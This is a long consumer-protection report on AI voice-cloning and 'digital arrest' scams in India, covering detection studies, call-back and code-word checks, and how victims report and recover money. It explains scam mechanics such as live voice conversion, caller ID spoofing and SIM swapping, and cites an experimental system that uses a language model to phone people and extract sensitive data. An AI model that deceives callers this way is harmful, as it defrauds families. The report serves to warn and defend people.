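# Technical Sagar and warnings about AI voice cloning scams in India

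## Who Technical Sagar is and what can be traced to him

Voice cloning uses AI and a recording of a person to produce new speech that sounds like them. In India, fraudsters use it in phone calls to get money from families. Moneylife's *Fraud Alert* describes a woman in Mumbai who answered a WhatsApp voice call and heard a voice that sounded exactly like her nephew's. The caller claimed to be under arrest after an accident and wanted ₹1 lakh (100,000 rupees) for bail immediately. In a similar scenario in the newspaper Patrika (2025), a parent answers an evening call from an unknown number and hears a son or daughter crying for "Papa" because of an accident and the police.

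These are fake-relative calls, in which a fraudster poses as a family member in trouble and asks for money. In a fake-official call, the fraudster poses as police, a bank or a government agency. Two defences recur in this report. A code word is a secret word that a family agrees on in advance and asks for when they doubt a caller's identity. A call-back means hanging up and ringing the person or office on a number the family already knows is correct. An accountant in Bengaluru did something similar when a video caller with his boss's face and voice told him to pay a vendor. According to Moneylife, he noticed that the lip movements were slightly off and checked with his real boss.

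Technical Sagar is a Hindi-language YouTube channel about cybersecurity and internet fraud, which makes it a natural place for an Indian family to look for a warning about voice cloning scams. Abhishek Sagar runs it. Two profiles agree on his name, though neither is a strong source. India TV's *Top 10 YouTube technology channels to enlighten and entertain*, an undated list, describes him as a known ethical hacker (someone who breaks into computer systems with permission, to find their weak points) and gives the channel almost 1.4 million subscribers. An unsigned blog post, technosagar420's *Top 5 Tech YouTube Channels in India (2023)* (2023), gives a start date of 20 December 2014, a base in Delhi and 2.96 million subscribers. The India TV list is probably several years older than the blog post, because it gives Technical Guruji, the biggest Indian channel on both lists, 9.4 million subscribers,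 while the blog post gives it 22.9 million.

The blog says Technical Sagar covers hacking, the dark web, scams and fraud, unlike channels that mostly review gadgets. He also sells hacking courses, but the blog tells readers not to buy any because YouTube has plenty of free lessons. The post is therefore unlikely to be his own publicity, even though the blog's name contains "sagar".

Technical Sagar is easily confused with Sagar Sinha, a YouTuber with a similar name and a following of similar size (3.4 million subscribers in March 2024). Sinha is described on the influencer-marketing platform Qoruz as a finance educator, corporate trainer and motivational speaker who offers workshops and seminars. Nothing found connects him with Technical Sagar. The subscriber counts are no reason to think the two are the same man, even though they could reflect one channel's growth between 2023 and 2024.

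Web searches in English and Hindi found no video by Abhishek Sagar about voice cloning and no title, transcript or viewer comment suggesting one, and a news search found no press report. This is weak evidence that no such video exists, because search tools cover YouTube thinly and the searches did not reach the channel's own list of uploads, which is the first place to look. A warning about cloned voices would suit a channel on internet fraud, but both profiles date from April 2023 or earlier and could not mention a newer video. For now, no account of the scam, demonstration or advice can fairly be attributed to him, and there is no audience response to report. Anyone who receives a clip said to be his can check for it on the channel.

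Warnings by other Indian creators are easier to trace. In February 2026, Hyderabad's police commissioner shared a video by the creator Deepak Karamungikar about digital arrest, a fraud in which fake officers keep a victim on a video call under threat of arrest until the victim pays. This gave the warning a police chief's backing and took it beyond Karamungikar's followers, though how far is unclear because no view count turned up.

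*You Can No Longer Trust Anything You See on Social Media* (Mukesh, 2026) reports that a video by another YouTuber, Ishan Sharma, went viral around the same time. In the video, Sharma turns into Taylor Swift, the actor Ranveer Singh, Donald Trump and the businessman Vijay Mallya, and says that AI made all of it. He meant to show that AI can alter faces, voices and identities without viewers noticing. His warning is about social media, but a parent could draw the same lesson about a voice on the phone. Neither video has any known link to Technical Sagar.

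## How a fake-relative or fake-official call is carried out

A businessman nearly sent money for his son's medical bills in London after hearing what he took to be his son's voice, but his son was in Bengaluru. Shiva Prakash Devaraju, an Indian Police Service officer and cyber forensic specialist, recalled the case in Outlook Money's *Trust N.R. Narayana Murthy?*. Devaraju said the fraudster took less than a minute of the son's speech from an Instagram reel, fed it into a voice-cloning tool and had a near-perfect copy in under an hour. The father believed he was about to pay into his son's account. The case rests on Devaraju's recollection, and the article doesn't give the names of those involved, the date, the sum or what stopped the payment.

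### From a recording to a payment

A fraudster planning a fake-relative call needs a recording of one family member and the phone number of another who might pay. Estimates of how much audio a clone takes vary widely. Outlook Money puts it at a few seconds from a WhatsApp voice note, while Lasa, Alobera and López (2025), of the security company NCC Group, put it at as little as five minutes in *Voice Impersonation and DeepFake Vishing in Realtime*. The NCC Group figure is for a clone that has to be convincing in a live conversation, which probably explains much of the gap. The attempt can fail at this point if the relative has posted no speech online. The recordings may also need cleaning, as the NCC Group team found with public clips of executives, which often had background noise or other people talking.

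Cloning software separates what a person said from how that person sounds. *The Age of Sensorial Zero Trust* (2025) describes two neural networks that do this. An encoder represents characteristics of the voice, such as pitch and rhythm, as numbers. A decoder then applies those characteristics to new words.

A fraudster can make the cloned voice speak by typing or by talking. If they type, the software reads each sentence aloud, and the typing causes an unnatural delay before every answer. Recording the sentences in advance removes the delay, but then the "relative" cannot answer a question the fraudster did not foresee. Live conversion avoids both problems by turning the fraudster's voice into the relative's as the fraudster talks.

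*Realtime AI-Supported Voice Conversion (Deepfake) and its applications on Vishing*, by Alobera, López and Lasa, outlines a live voice converter that the NCC Group team built and used in security tests on real organisations ("vishing" is phishing by voice call). The team's callers obtained confidential information and persuaded staff to reset passwords and change email addresses. The team believes nobody could reasonably expect the targets to notice. The paper is good evidence that live conversion works, but NCC Group sells such tests and gives no success rate, so it is hard to judge how often. The tests also don't show whether fraudsters who ring Indian families use live conversion. Even a perfect live clone has a weakness, because the caller may know very little about the relative's life.

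The call may come from an unknown number, in which case the caller has to explain why the relative is not using their own phone. Caller ID spoofing, which displays a number other than the caller's own, avoids this problem. In *Users Really Do Answer Telephone Scams*, Tu, Doupé and colleagues made scam calls to 3,000 people at a university, without warning them, in 10 experiments over a working week, and found spoofing very effective. Spoofing changes only the number displayed, so a call back to the relative's usual number still reaches the real relative.

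The caller then describes an emergency that requires money. *When What You See Isn't Real* (Ghosh, 2025), a guide from the Indian fact-checking outlet BOOM, lists bail, ransom and medical bills as typical reasons. Any of them also explains why the caller sounds distressed and cannot wait. The cloned voice may not have to speak for long. Entrepreneur India's *Beware! Someone Might Use Your Loved One's Voice To Scam You* describes a call to Jennifer DeStefano, a mother in Arizona, who heard what sounded like her 15-year-old daughter sobbing a few words before a man took over and threatened to harm the girl. DeStefano was certain that it was her daughter's voice. Her certainty does not prove that AI produced it, but a fraudster with a mediocre clone could use the same approach, playing a few seconds of crying before a human accomplice does the talking. Such a story fails if the parent knows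 where the child is, so the father in Devaraju's case must have thought it possible that his son was in London.

The fraudster insists on secrecy and speed because a parent who rings a spouse or waits ten minutes may learn that the child is safe. Devaraju believes these scams succeed when victims feel "emotionally cornered and time-pressed". Even then, a good clone does not guarantee success. In October 2024 the telecom businessman Sunil Bharti Mittal revealed that fraudsters had cloned his voice and called a senior executive in Dubai to ask for a large transfer. According to Outlook Money, the imitation was very precise, but the executive was alert and did not fall for it.

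Finally, the fraudster needs an account to receive the money. The victim may pay by ordinary bank transfer or through UPI (Unified Payments Interface), India's system for instant transfers between bank accounts by phone. *Digital Arrest*, an article from the Indian government's policy think tank, NITI Aayog, reports that criminals split the money from fake-official calls into smaller amounts, pass it through several accounts and eventually move it abroad. Money from a fake-relative call could take the same route. The last easy chance to stop the fraud is therefore before the victim approves the payment.

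### Whether listeners can tell a clone from a real voice

All of this assumes that the cloned voice can pass for the real person's. Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025) tested that in *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, using 604 online listeners and clones of 220 speakers, all of them US residents. They gave 304 of the listeners pairs of clips and asked whether the same person was speaking in both, without mentioning AI. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the median listener answered "same" 83% of the time. The median rate of "same" answers was 100% for two real clips of one speaker and 11% for two different people with similar voices, so listeners were not answering "same" to everything.

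The other 300 listeners heard one clip at a time and judged whether it was real or AI-generated. They correctly identified 60.8% of the clones and 67.4% of the real clips, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. The first task is closer to a fake-relative call, although the second gets more attention in discussions of deepfakes. A parent answering the phone is trying to recognise a child and may never consider that the voice could be synthetic.

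A larger experiment gives a lower figure for recognition. *VIPBench* (Tang and Groh, 2026) collected 124,876 judgments from 1,290 listeners on the voices of 100 American public figures. Listeners heard a clone and a real recording of its source as the same person in 59% of responses, only about ten percentage points below the 69% for two real recordings of the same speaker from different occasions. People often fail to match two recordings of a voice they don't know, and in about four fifths of all the judgments the listener could not name the speaker.

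People do not seem to have become better at recognising fake voices, even though voice cloning is now familiar from the news. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, Müller and Choong (2026) repeated a 2021 online game in which players label clips as real or fake. The new round had 1,768 players, 35,532 judgments and 138 speech systems, against 472 players and 13 systems in 2021. Accuracy on fakes hardly changed, from 72.9% to 71.2%, and was only 61.3% for commercial systems. Accuracy on real speech fell from 72.7% to 64.1% because players had become more suspicious of everything. That suspicion would be a problem in a family, since a parent who distrusts every upset caller may hang up on a child who needs help.

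Practice seems to help a little at best. In the same game, which showed the right answer after each clip, accuracy was 67% in players' first five rounds and 71% among those who had played more than 15. Some of that gain may come from weaker players giving up early. *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech* reports that brief training changed listeners' brain responses to AI voices but did not make listeners better at telling those voices from human ones.

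These experiments mostly used neutral sentences, but *Can You Tell It's AI?* (Bhatti, Ahtisham and colleagues, 2026) used the openings of scam calls about bank fraud, tax fraud, a lottery and a prize. Human speakers and AI voices read the same scripts in calm and urgent versions. The 22 participants judged 16 clips and were right 37.5% of the time. Most participants took six of the eight AI clips for human and five of the eight human clips for AI. They relied on pauses, filler words and emotion, which the AI clips also contained. The exact percentage means little because there were so few listeners and voices. The AI voices were generic, not copies of real people, so the experiment is more relevant to fake-official calls, where the victim has never heard the "officer" before, than to fake-relative calls.

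A parent knows a child's voice far better than these listeners knew theirs, and this is the main reason to doubt that the numbers carry over. The evidence on familiarity is mixed:

- *Hello, It's Me* (2021) found that listeners were more sceptical of fakes of voices they knew better, but its cloning system is now old.
- López-Jareño, Romero and colleagues (2025), in *Perception of Audio Deepfakes in Spanish and Japanese*, tested 28 Spanish listeners. For clips from Spanish celebrity interviews, accuracy was 76.7% when they knew the voice and 73.9% when they did not, which was not a significant difference. Language mattered more: they scored 65.8% on Spanish clips and 55.2% on Japanese ones.
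- *Perception and Social Evaluation of Cloned and Recorded Voices* had 47 people rate clones of their own voice and a friend's. They found the clones less trustworthy than real recordings, or about equally so, while strangers tended to rate the clones higher.

The experiment closest to a fake-relative call is *You Creep! It Really Worked!* (2025), which recruited seven pairs of relatives or friends. Its researchers cloned familiar voices and placed calls that appeared to come from a trusted number. The combination was highly persuasive, and participants thought it would work particularly well with a family emergency. Fourteen people are too few to establish a success rate, and the trusted number may have persuaded them as much as the voice did. Still, the result makes it unsafe to assume that a parent would recognise a clone of their child's voice as fake.

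The length of the call also matters. In Barrington and colleagues' experiments, longer clips made it easier to tell real speech from AI, but also made listeners more likely to think two clips came from the same person. Short bursts of crying would give a parent very little to judge by. In their 2024 preprint, Barrington and colleagues add that their listeners were concentrating on the voice, whereas people on a real call may pay less attention to it and be easier to fool. Hany Farid, one of the three researchers, has a commercial interest in the problem because he co-founded a company that develops detection technology, but the argument is plausible on its own.

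None of these experiments used Hindi or another Indian language. The Spanish results suggest that people judge voices best in their own language, so a parent whose first language is Hindi might judge a Hindi clone more accurately than an English one, if the software clones Hindi no better than English.

### Digital arrest and what it needs from AI

Fake-official calls depend much less on a recognisable voice. The best-known Indian form is digital arrest, which has no basis in law. NITI Aayog's article, by the consultant Sadhna Singh, describes how it unfolds.

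The first contact may be a routine call about a parcel or a request to verify identity documents. The caller then claims to be from the police, customs or another agency and accuses the victim of money laundering, drug trafficking or a similar crime. The caller sends forged documents and arrest warrants, and sometimes uses doctored videos and a spoofed number. The fake officers threaten to arrest the victim, freeze their bank accounts or cancel their passport, and forbid them to involve family or a lawyer. They say the victim can avoid this by paying a "fine" or "security deposit" by UPI, cryptocurrency or gift card. Victims often discover the fraud only when they contact the real authorities.

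Almost none of this needs AI. A scammer can get a uniform from a costume shop and use ordinary software to make a warrant with an official seal. The victim does not know what the supposed officer sounds like, so there is no voice to clone. The scam works mainly by making victims afraid of arrest and isolating them from their families, and both tactics are much older than voice cloning. Singh's account does not mention cloned voices. The doctored videos might involve AI, but simple editing could serve the same purpose.

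AI can still make such calls cheaper or more convincing. A fraudster could copy the face and voice of a particular official whom the victim has seen on television. Software could also make the calls. Bhatti and colleagues cite an experimental system that combines a language model with synthetic speech and a phone connection. In controlled tests, it extracted sensitive information from people. A fraudster could use one such system to make many calls at once without hiring anyone to play the officer.

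A single call can also combine a fake relative and a fake official. In the Mumbai case reported by Moneylife, the supposed nephew was said to be under arrest and in need of bail. The victim may first hear a relative's cloned voice and recognise it. A fake policeman, whose voice doesn't need to be cloned, may then take the phone and use fear of the police to keep the victim talking.

### How common the fraud is

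In 2023, the security software company McAfee surveyed over 7,000 people in seven countries about AI voice scams. According to Entrepreneur India, 20% of the Indian respondents had experienced one and another 27% knew someone who had, for a total of 47%. The article does not give the wording of the question or the number of Indian respondents, both of which affect how to interpret the figures. Several respondents who "knew someone" could also be referring to the same victim.

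A more basic difficulty is that respondents had to decide for themselves whether a voice was AI, and listeners in controlled experiments are often wrong about that. A victim of a good clone might never realise it, while someone who fell for a human impersonator might blame AI after reading about it in the news. The 20% is best read as the share of respondents who believed this had happened to them. The figure is also more than three years old, and cloning has become easier since. The survey provides better evidence that fraudsters have plenty of recordings to choose from. It found that 43% of the Indian respondents shared their voice online once or twice a week, and 8% did so more than 11 times a week.

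Official and semi-official totals are larger and newer but cover far more than voice-cloning scams. According to a 2025 report on AI-powered cybercrime quoted by Outlook Money, cybercriminals in the state of Karnataka took nearly ₹938 crore (9.38 billion rupees) between January and May 2025. The article attributes that sum to cybercriminals in general and gives no separate share for AI or cloned voices.

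The national figure in NITI Aayog's article has the same limitation, because it does not separate cloned-voice fraud from other kinds, such as fake payment requests and investment scams. It also measures money saved rather than losses: by early 2025, India's reporting system for financial cyber fraud, launched in 2021, had saved over ₹3,431 crore across 9.94 lakh (994,000) complaints. Neither total can be used to estimate how many Indian families have received a call in a relative's cloned voice.

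Such calls are hard to count. Few families record their phone calls, whereas investigators can examine a video after the fraud. Outlook Money's two cloned-voice cases, the London medical bills and the Mittal call, ended without a payment. Its confirmed losses come from fake videos. A 59-year-old man in Pune lost ₹43 lakh (4.3 million rupees) after watching a video in which the Infosys founder N. R. Narayana Murthy and his wife appeared to endorse a trading platform. Police later confirmed that the video was a deepfake.

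## How to check who is calling

Listeners often take a clone for the real person, so a family needs a check that doesn't depend on the voice. For an urgent call from someone who sounds like a relative, this order makes sense:

1. Pay nothing during the call, and don't read out a PIN or one-time password.
2. Hang up.
3. Ring the relative on the number already saved in the phone.
4. If they don't answer, ring someone who is probably with them or knows where they are, such as a spouse, flatmate or colleague.
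5. If nobody can reach the relative and the caller rings again, ask for the code word.

Most of this advice comes from Indian public guidance, not all of which recommends code words. An undated article on Vikaspedia, a government-backed online encyclopedia, tells families to agree on a code word today, ask for it in any distress call, and always hang up and ring the person's original mobile number. A scam handbook from the Indian Cyber Crime Coordination Centre (I4C), the Home Ministry's cybercrime unit, doesn't mention code words. The handbook, hosted on Indian Bank's website, tells readers to confirm a relative's request for money by phone or in person. That advice is on a page about fake social media accounts, where hearing the relative's voice would be enough to confirm the request. If the voice may be cloned, a phone check works only when the person asked for money places the call.

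State-owned banks differ in the same way. UCO Bank's *Beware of AI Voice Scams!* (2024) recommends both a secret family word and contact through a known channel, while Punjab & Sind Bank's *AI Vishing Scam* (2025) recommends only a communication method the family has agreed on beforehand. The strictest rule is in *AI-Powered Manipulation*, a set of training slides by Misbahuddin, a scientist at the government computing research centre C-DAC. He would allow no emergency transfer without both a call-back and a code word. That seems reasonable for a large sum, but for a small one it is probably enough if the relative answers their own phone and confirms the story.

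Vikaspedia puts the code word before the call-back. Calling back first is better for most families because it needs no preparation, and staying on the line gives the caller more time to pressure them or try to get the code word.

### How call-back works and fails

Calling back works because the parent chooses the number, so caller ID spoofing doesn't affect it. The businessman who nearly paid his son's supposed medical bills in London would have reached his son in Bengaluru by calling him. Using a saved number is essential because returning a call from an unknown number only reaches the fraudster.

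The check fails if the fraudster controls the relative's number. In SIM swapping, as Indian Bank's handbook explains, a fraudster transfers someone's number to another SIM card and then receives that person's calls and texts. A long loss of network on the relative's phone is a warning sign. Call forwarding can also divert the relative's calls. Misbahuddin's slides list a scam in which a supposed courier asks people to dial a code to confirm a delivery, and some such codes forward the victim's calls to another phone. If the fraudster has hijacked only the relative's WhatsApp account, an ordinary phone call still goes to the relative's SIM, so a parent who got the first call on WhatsApp should call back over the phone network.

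A more ordinary problem is that the relative doesn't pick up. They may be in class, on a flight or asleep, and a fraudster who has read their travel posts may have timed the call for this. An unanswered call isn't evidence that the emergency is real. The parent can then turn to the second relative. If the caller says the son is at a police station or hospital, the parent can also look up its number independently and ask.

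A parent may be afraid to hang up on a caller who threatens to hurt their child, as Jennifer DeStefano's caller did. Someone else in the house can call the child from another phone while the parent stays on the line.

### Code words, private questions and listening for faults

A code word helps when calling back can't settle who is calling, such as when a daughter really has lost her phone and is ringing from a stranger's. It works because cloning software copies only her voice, not her memories. Vikaspedia's assurance that "an AI bot cannot know your family secret" is too strong, because the scammer can learn the word, possibly from the parent. For example, a sobbing caller may say she is too frightened to remember it, and the parent may prompt her with the first syllable.

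Age UK's *AI scams*, a British charity's guide for older people, advises families never to share their safe phrase by text or online. That rules out the family WhatsApp group, where anyone who gets into one member's account could search for it. Scientific American's *Defend Yourself against AI Impostor Scams with a Safe Word* recommends sharing it in person and memorising it. Memorising it is harder, because a frightened teenager may not remember a word the family chose two years earlier and never used. Practising it now and then would help, and so would choosing a word tied to a shared memory that nobody has posted about.

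Many families will not have agreed on a code word. They can ask a private question instead, and UCO Bank lists a caller's inability to answer questions about past incidents as a red flag. Social media may reveal a pet's name, a school or a birthday, so a better question is what the family ate on the last visit, which probably only those who were there know. The caller may dodge the question by crying or handing the phone to a "policeman". A real relative in shock might also fail to answer, so the parent should go back to trying other numbers and still not pay.

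Vikaspedia also advises listening for robotic pauses and unnatural background noise. But a poor mobile connection can cause these too, and a good clone may not have them. Relying on pauses misled listeners in Bhatti and colleagues' experiment. Such oddities are a reason to be careful, but their absence doesn't make it safe to send money.

For video calls, Vikaspedia suggests asking the caller to wave a hand in front of their face or turn their head, which should make a fake image glitch. Age UK says that this used to be good advice and that fakes can now pass both tests. The safer course is to assume Age UK is right. If the face breaks up when the hand passes, the parent has reason to suspect a fake, but an image that doesn't glitch proves very little.

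### A worked example

Some arithmetic with illustrative numbers shows how much more a parent can learn about who is calling from a code word than from a voice. The figure for how often a clone sounds right is close to the 83% that Barrington and colleagues found for listeners who didn't know the speakers, and the other numbers are guesses.

Suppose families receive 1,000 urgent calls for money from unknown numbers, and 200 of the calls are genuine. A genuine relative sounds right 95% of the time and a clone 80% of the time. A relative gives the correct code word 70% of the time and a fraudster 1%.

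| What the parent observes | Genuine calls (of 200) | Fake calls (of 800) | Chance that the call is genuine |
|---|---|---|---|
| The voice sounds right | 190 | 640 | 190 ÷ 830 = 23% |
| The voice sounds wrong | 10 | 160 | 10 ÷ 170 = 6% |
| The caller gives the correct word | 140 | 8 | 140 ÷ 148 = 95% |
| The caller gives a wrong word or none | 60 | 792 | 60 ÷ 852 = 7% |

Before hearing anything, the parent should give the call a 20% chance of being genuine. A familiar voice raises that chance only to 23%, because clones sound familiar nearly as often as real relatives do. A correct code word raises it to 95%, because a real relative is 70 times as likely as a fraudster to know it.

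The 7% means that about one in fourteen callers who fail the test is a real relative in trouble. The risk to the relative is much larger, since 60 of the 200 genuine callers, or 30%, have forgotten the word. Parents who treat a wrong word as proof of fraud would abandon all 60. A wrong word is a good reason to wait before sending money, but not to stop looking for the relative.

A leaked word weakens the test more than a forgotten one. If only half of the genuine relatives remember the word, a correct answer still means a 93% chance that the caller is genuine (100 ÷ 108), though more relatives who need help will fail the test. If the word leaks and fraudsters get it right 10% of the time, that chance is only 64% (140 ÷ 220). The results also depend on the starting guess about how many calls are genuine. If half of all such calls were genuine, a caller with the wrong word would still have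 a 23% chance of being real (150 ÷ 645).

### When the caller claims to be an official

When a caller claims to be a police officer, it helps to know the law and have a way to reach the real office. A family code word is no use here, because a real officer wouldn't know it either.

Storyboard18, an Indian news site, cites the Ministry of Home Affairs as saying that Indian law doesn't specifically recognise digital arrest. Indian Bank's handbook goes further, stating that no such process exists, that police and government officials never interrogate people by video call, and that no official asks for money that way. Hanging up on such a call is therefore not escaping from custody. The police can still arrest people in person, and a caller may know the victim's real address or identity number, but neither fact is a reason to stay on the line. A person who really is under investigation can deal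 with it at a police station, with a lawyer.

Official documents don't prove a caller's identity either, because they can be forged. Free Press Journal's *Supreme Court Urges RBI To Make Banks Compensate Digital Arrest Fraud Victims* describes an elderly couple who allegedly lost ₹1.05 crore (10.5 million rupees) to fraudsters with forged court orders. Their case led the Supreme Court to take up digital arrest fraud on its own initiative.

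To reach the real office, the person should hang up and call the number on its official website. The handbook warns against using phone numbers from search results, because fraudsters plant fake ones there, and against using any number the caller supplies. Free Press Journal's *How To Protect Yourself Against 'Digital Arrest'* recommends hanging up, reporting the call at the nearest police station and calling 1930, the national helpline for cyber fraud. It also suggests questioning callers about their identity and authority, but this advice is weaker because a practised fraudster has answers ready and the conversation keeps the victim on the line.

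These frauds can last long enough for a relative to interrupt them. Storyboard18 mentions an elderly woman who lost ₹20 crore over 68 days, and the online creator Ankush Bahuguna, whom fraudsters held for more than 40 hours.

Draft rules published by the Reserve Bank of India (RBI), the central bank, on 23 November 2026 would let customers name a trusted adult to approve transfers above a limit that the customer sets, according to Deccan Chronicle's *RBI Proposes 'Trusted Person' Approval For Online Fund Transfers* (2026). The bank would cancel the transfer if the trusted person didn't approve it within an hour. The RBI first proposed this in April for people aged 70 and over, and has now extended the proposal to anyone who wants it. It could also help with fake-relative calls, because if the trusted person is the son whose voice the fraudster has cloned, the approval request goes to the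 real son.

However, the draft has a large gap because it excludes UPI payments, which a caller in a hurry may well ask for. The RBI has also dropped an earlier plan for a compulsory one-hour delay.

### If the money has already gone

The victim should call 1930 immediately, then file a complaint on the National Cyber Crime Reporting Portal and tell their bank. Misbahuddin advises having the UPI ID or account number, transaction ID, amount and time ready for the call, and uploading screenshots, phone numbers and chat records with the complaint. He also warns victims not to delete messages, negotiate with the scammer or pay "recovery agents", who may be running a second scam.

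Fast reporting matters because a bank can hold only money that is still in an account, and fraudsters keep moving it, according to NITI Aayog. Vikaspedia calls the first hour after the fraud the "golden hour" for reporting, but gives no recovery rates by the hour.

Banks never hold most of the money that victims report losing. Ranjan (2026), in *Cyber fraud reporting system helped save Rs 11K crore since 2021*, gives figures that a minister presented to parliament. Between 2021 and 2025, people filed more than 65.89 lakh (6.589 million) complaints of financial cyber fraud and reported losing over ₹55,050 crore. Banks placed holds on ₹8,189 crore of that, or about 15%, and police opened formal cases for roughly 3% of the complaints. The government says the reporting system had "saved" ₹11,158 crore by July 2026, more than three times the early-2025 total in NITI Aayog's article. These figures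 cover every kind of financial cyber fraud, and a family that reports within minutes may do better than the average.

Victims also don't get their money back as soon as it is put on hold. Apraj reports in *Mumbai Police Help 6,096 Cyber Fraud Victims Recover ₹3.97 Crore* that Mumbai's police blocked ₹18.27 crore in two months and found ₹16.18 crore of it eligible for return, but only ₹3.97 crore had reached victims. The police were still processing the rest.

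Recovering frozen money has become easier since May 2026, when the Home Ministry launched an online Money Restoration Module. Victims can apply without visiting a government office or bank branch, according to *Cyber fraud victims can now seek online restoration of frozen funds* (The New Indian Express, 2026). *Telangana Police facilitates refund of Rs 139 crore to cyber fraud victims* (IANS, 2026) reports that in Telangana the module returned ₹27.23 crore to 9,355 people between June and 12 September without court orders. *Cybercrime Victims To Get Refunds Online* (Desai, 2026) says the module is open only to victims who promptly reported the fraud to 1930 or the portal and have a 14-digit acknowledgement number, which families should write down.

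Some victims of smaller frauds may soon have a claim against their bank as well. For frauds of up to ₹50,000, new RBI rules provide compensation of 85% of the net loss or ₹25,000, whichever is lower. According to Outlook Money's *Who pays when a digital fraud takes place*, the victim must report the fraud within five calendar days, both to the bank and to 1930 or the portal. Someone who lost ₹20,000 could get ₹17,000, and a loss of ₹40,000 would bring ₹25,000. The ₹1 lakh that the fake nephew in Mumbai demanded would be over the limit.

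The rules cover transactions from 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Fox Mandal's notice *RBI Revises Customer Protection Framework for Fraudulent Transactions*, so a payment made in December 2026 falls outside them. They may protect someone who was tricked into approving a payment, because the RBI said its draft would extend protection from unauthorised transactions to other fraudulent ones. It is safer for a family to check with its bank before relying on this.

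In October 2026, the Supreme Court urged the RBI to make banks repay at least the full loss when their own failures contribute to a fraud.

### Whether warnings change what people do

None of the Indian documents that recommend a code word cites an experiment on whether families remember or use it. The advice is based on reasoning about how the fraud works. That reasoning is strong for calling back, because it relies on how phone networks route calls. It is weaker for code words, because a frightened person has to remember them.

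Complaints in India about digital arrest, one of these frauds, fell steeply while public warnings were common. They dropped from 123,672 in 2024 to 58,249 in 2025, and there were 16,377 in the first half of 2026, according to IANS's *SC issues fresh directions to strengthen fight against digital arrest scams* (2026). Reported losses also fell substantially.

Warnings may have helped, but much else changed over the same period. In December 2025 the Supreme Court handed the investigation of these scams to the Central Bureau of Investigation and called for measures against the misuse of SIM cards and of the bank accounts that receive stolen money. The RBI's lawyer told the court in October 2026 that bank employees had helped prevent fraud. Some fraudsters may have switched to other stories. The figures also don't cover fake-relative calls, the only ones in which a code word would help.

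An experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could help randomly chosen families agree on a code word and practise calling back, give other families an ordinary leaflet, and phone both groups months later with a simulated emergency. Tu and colleagues made 3,000 scam calls to university staff and students, so calls on this scale are practical, though faking a child's distress would raise harder ethical questions. Real relatives would have to make some of the test calls from borrowed phones, to measure how often families turn away a genuine caller.
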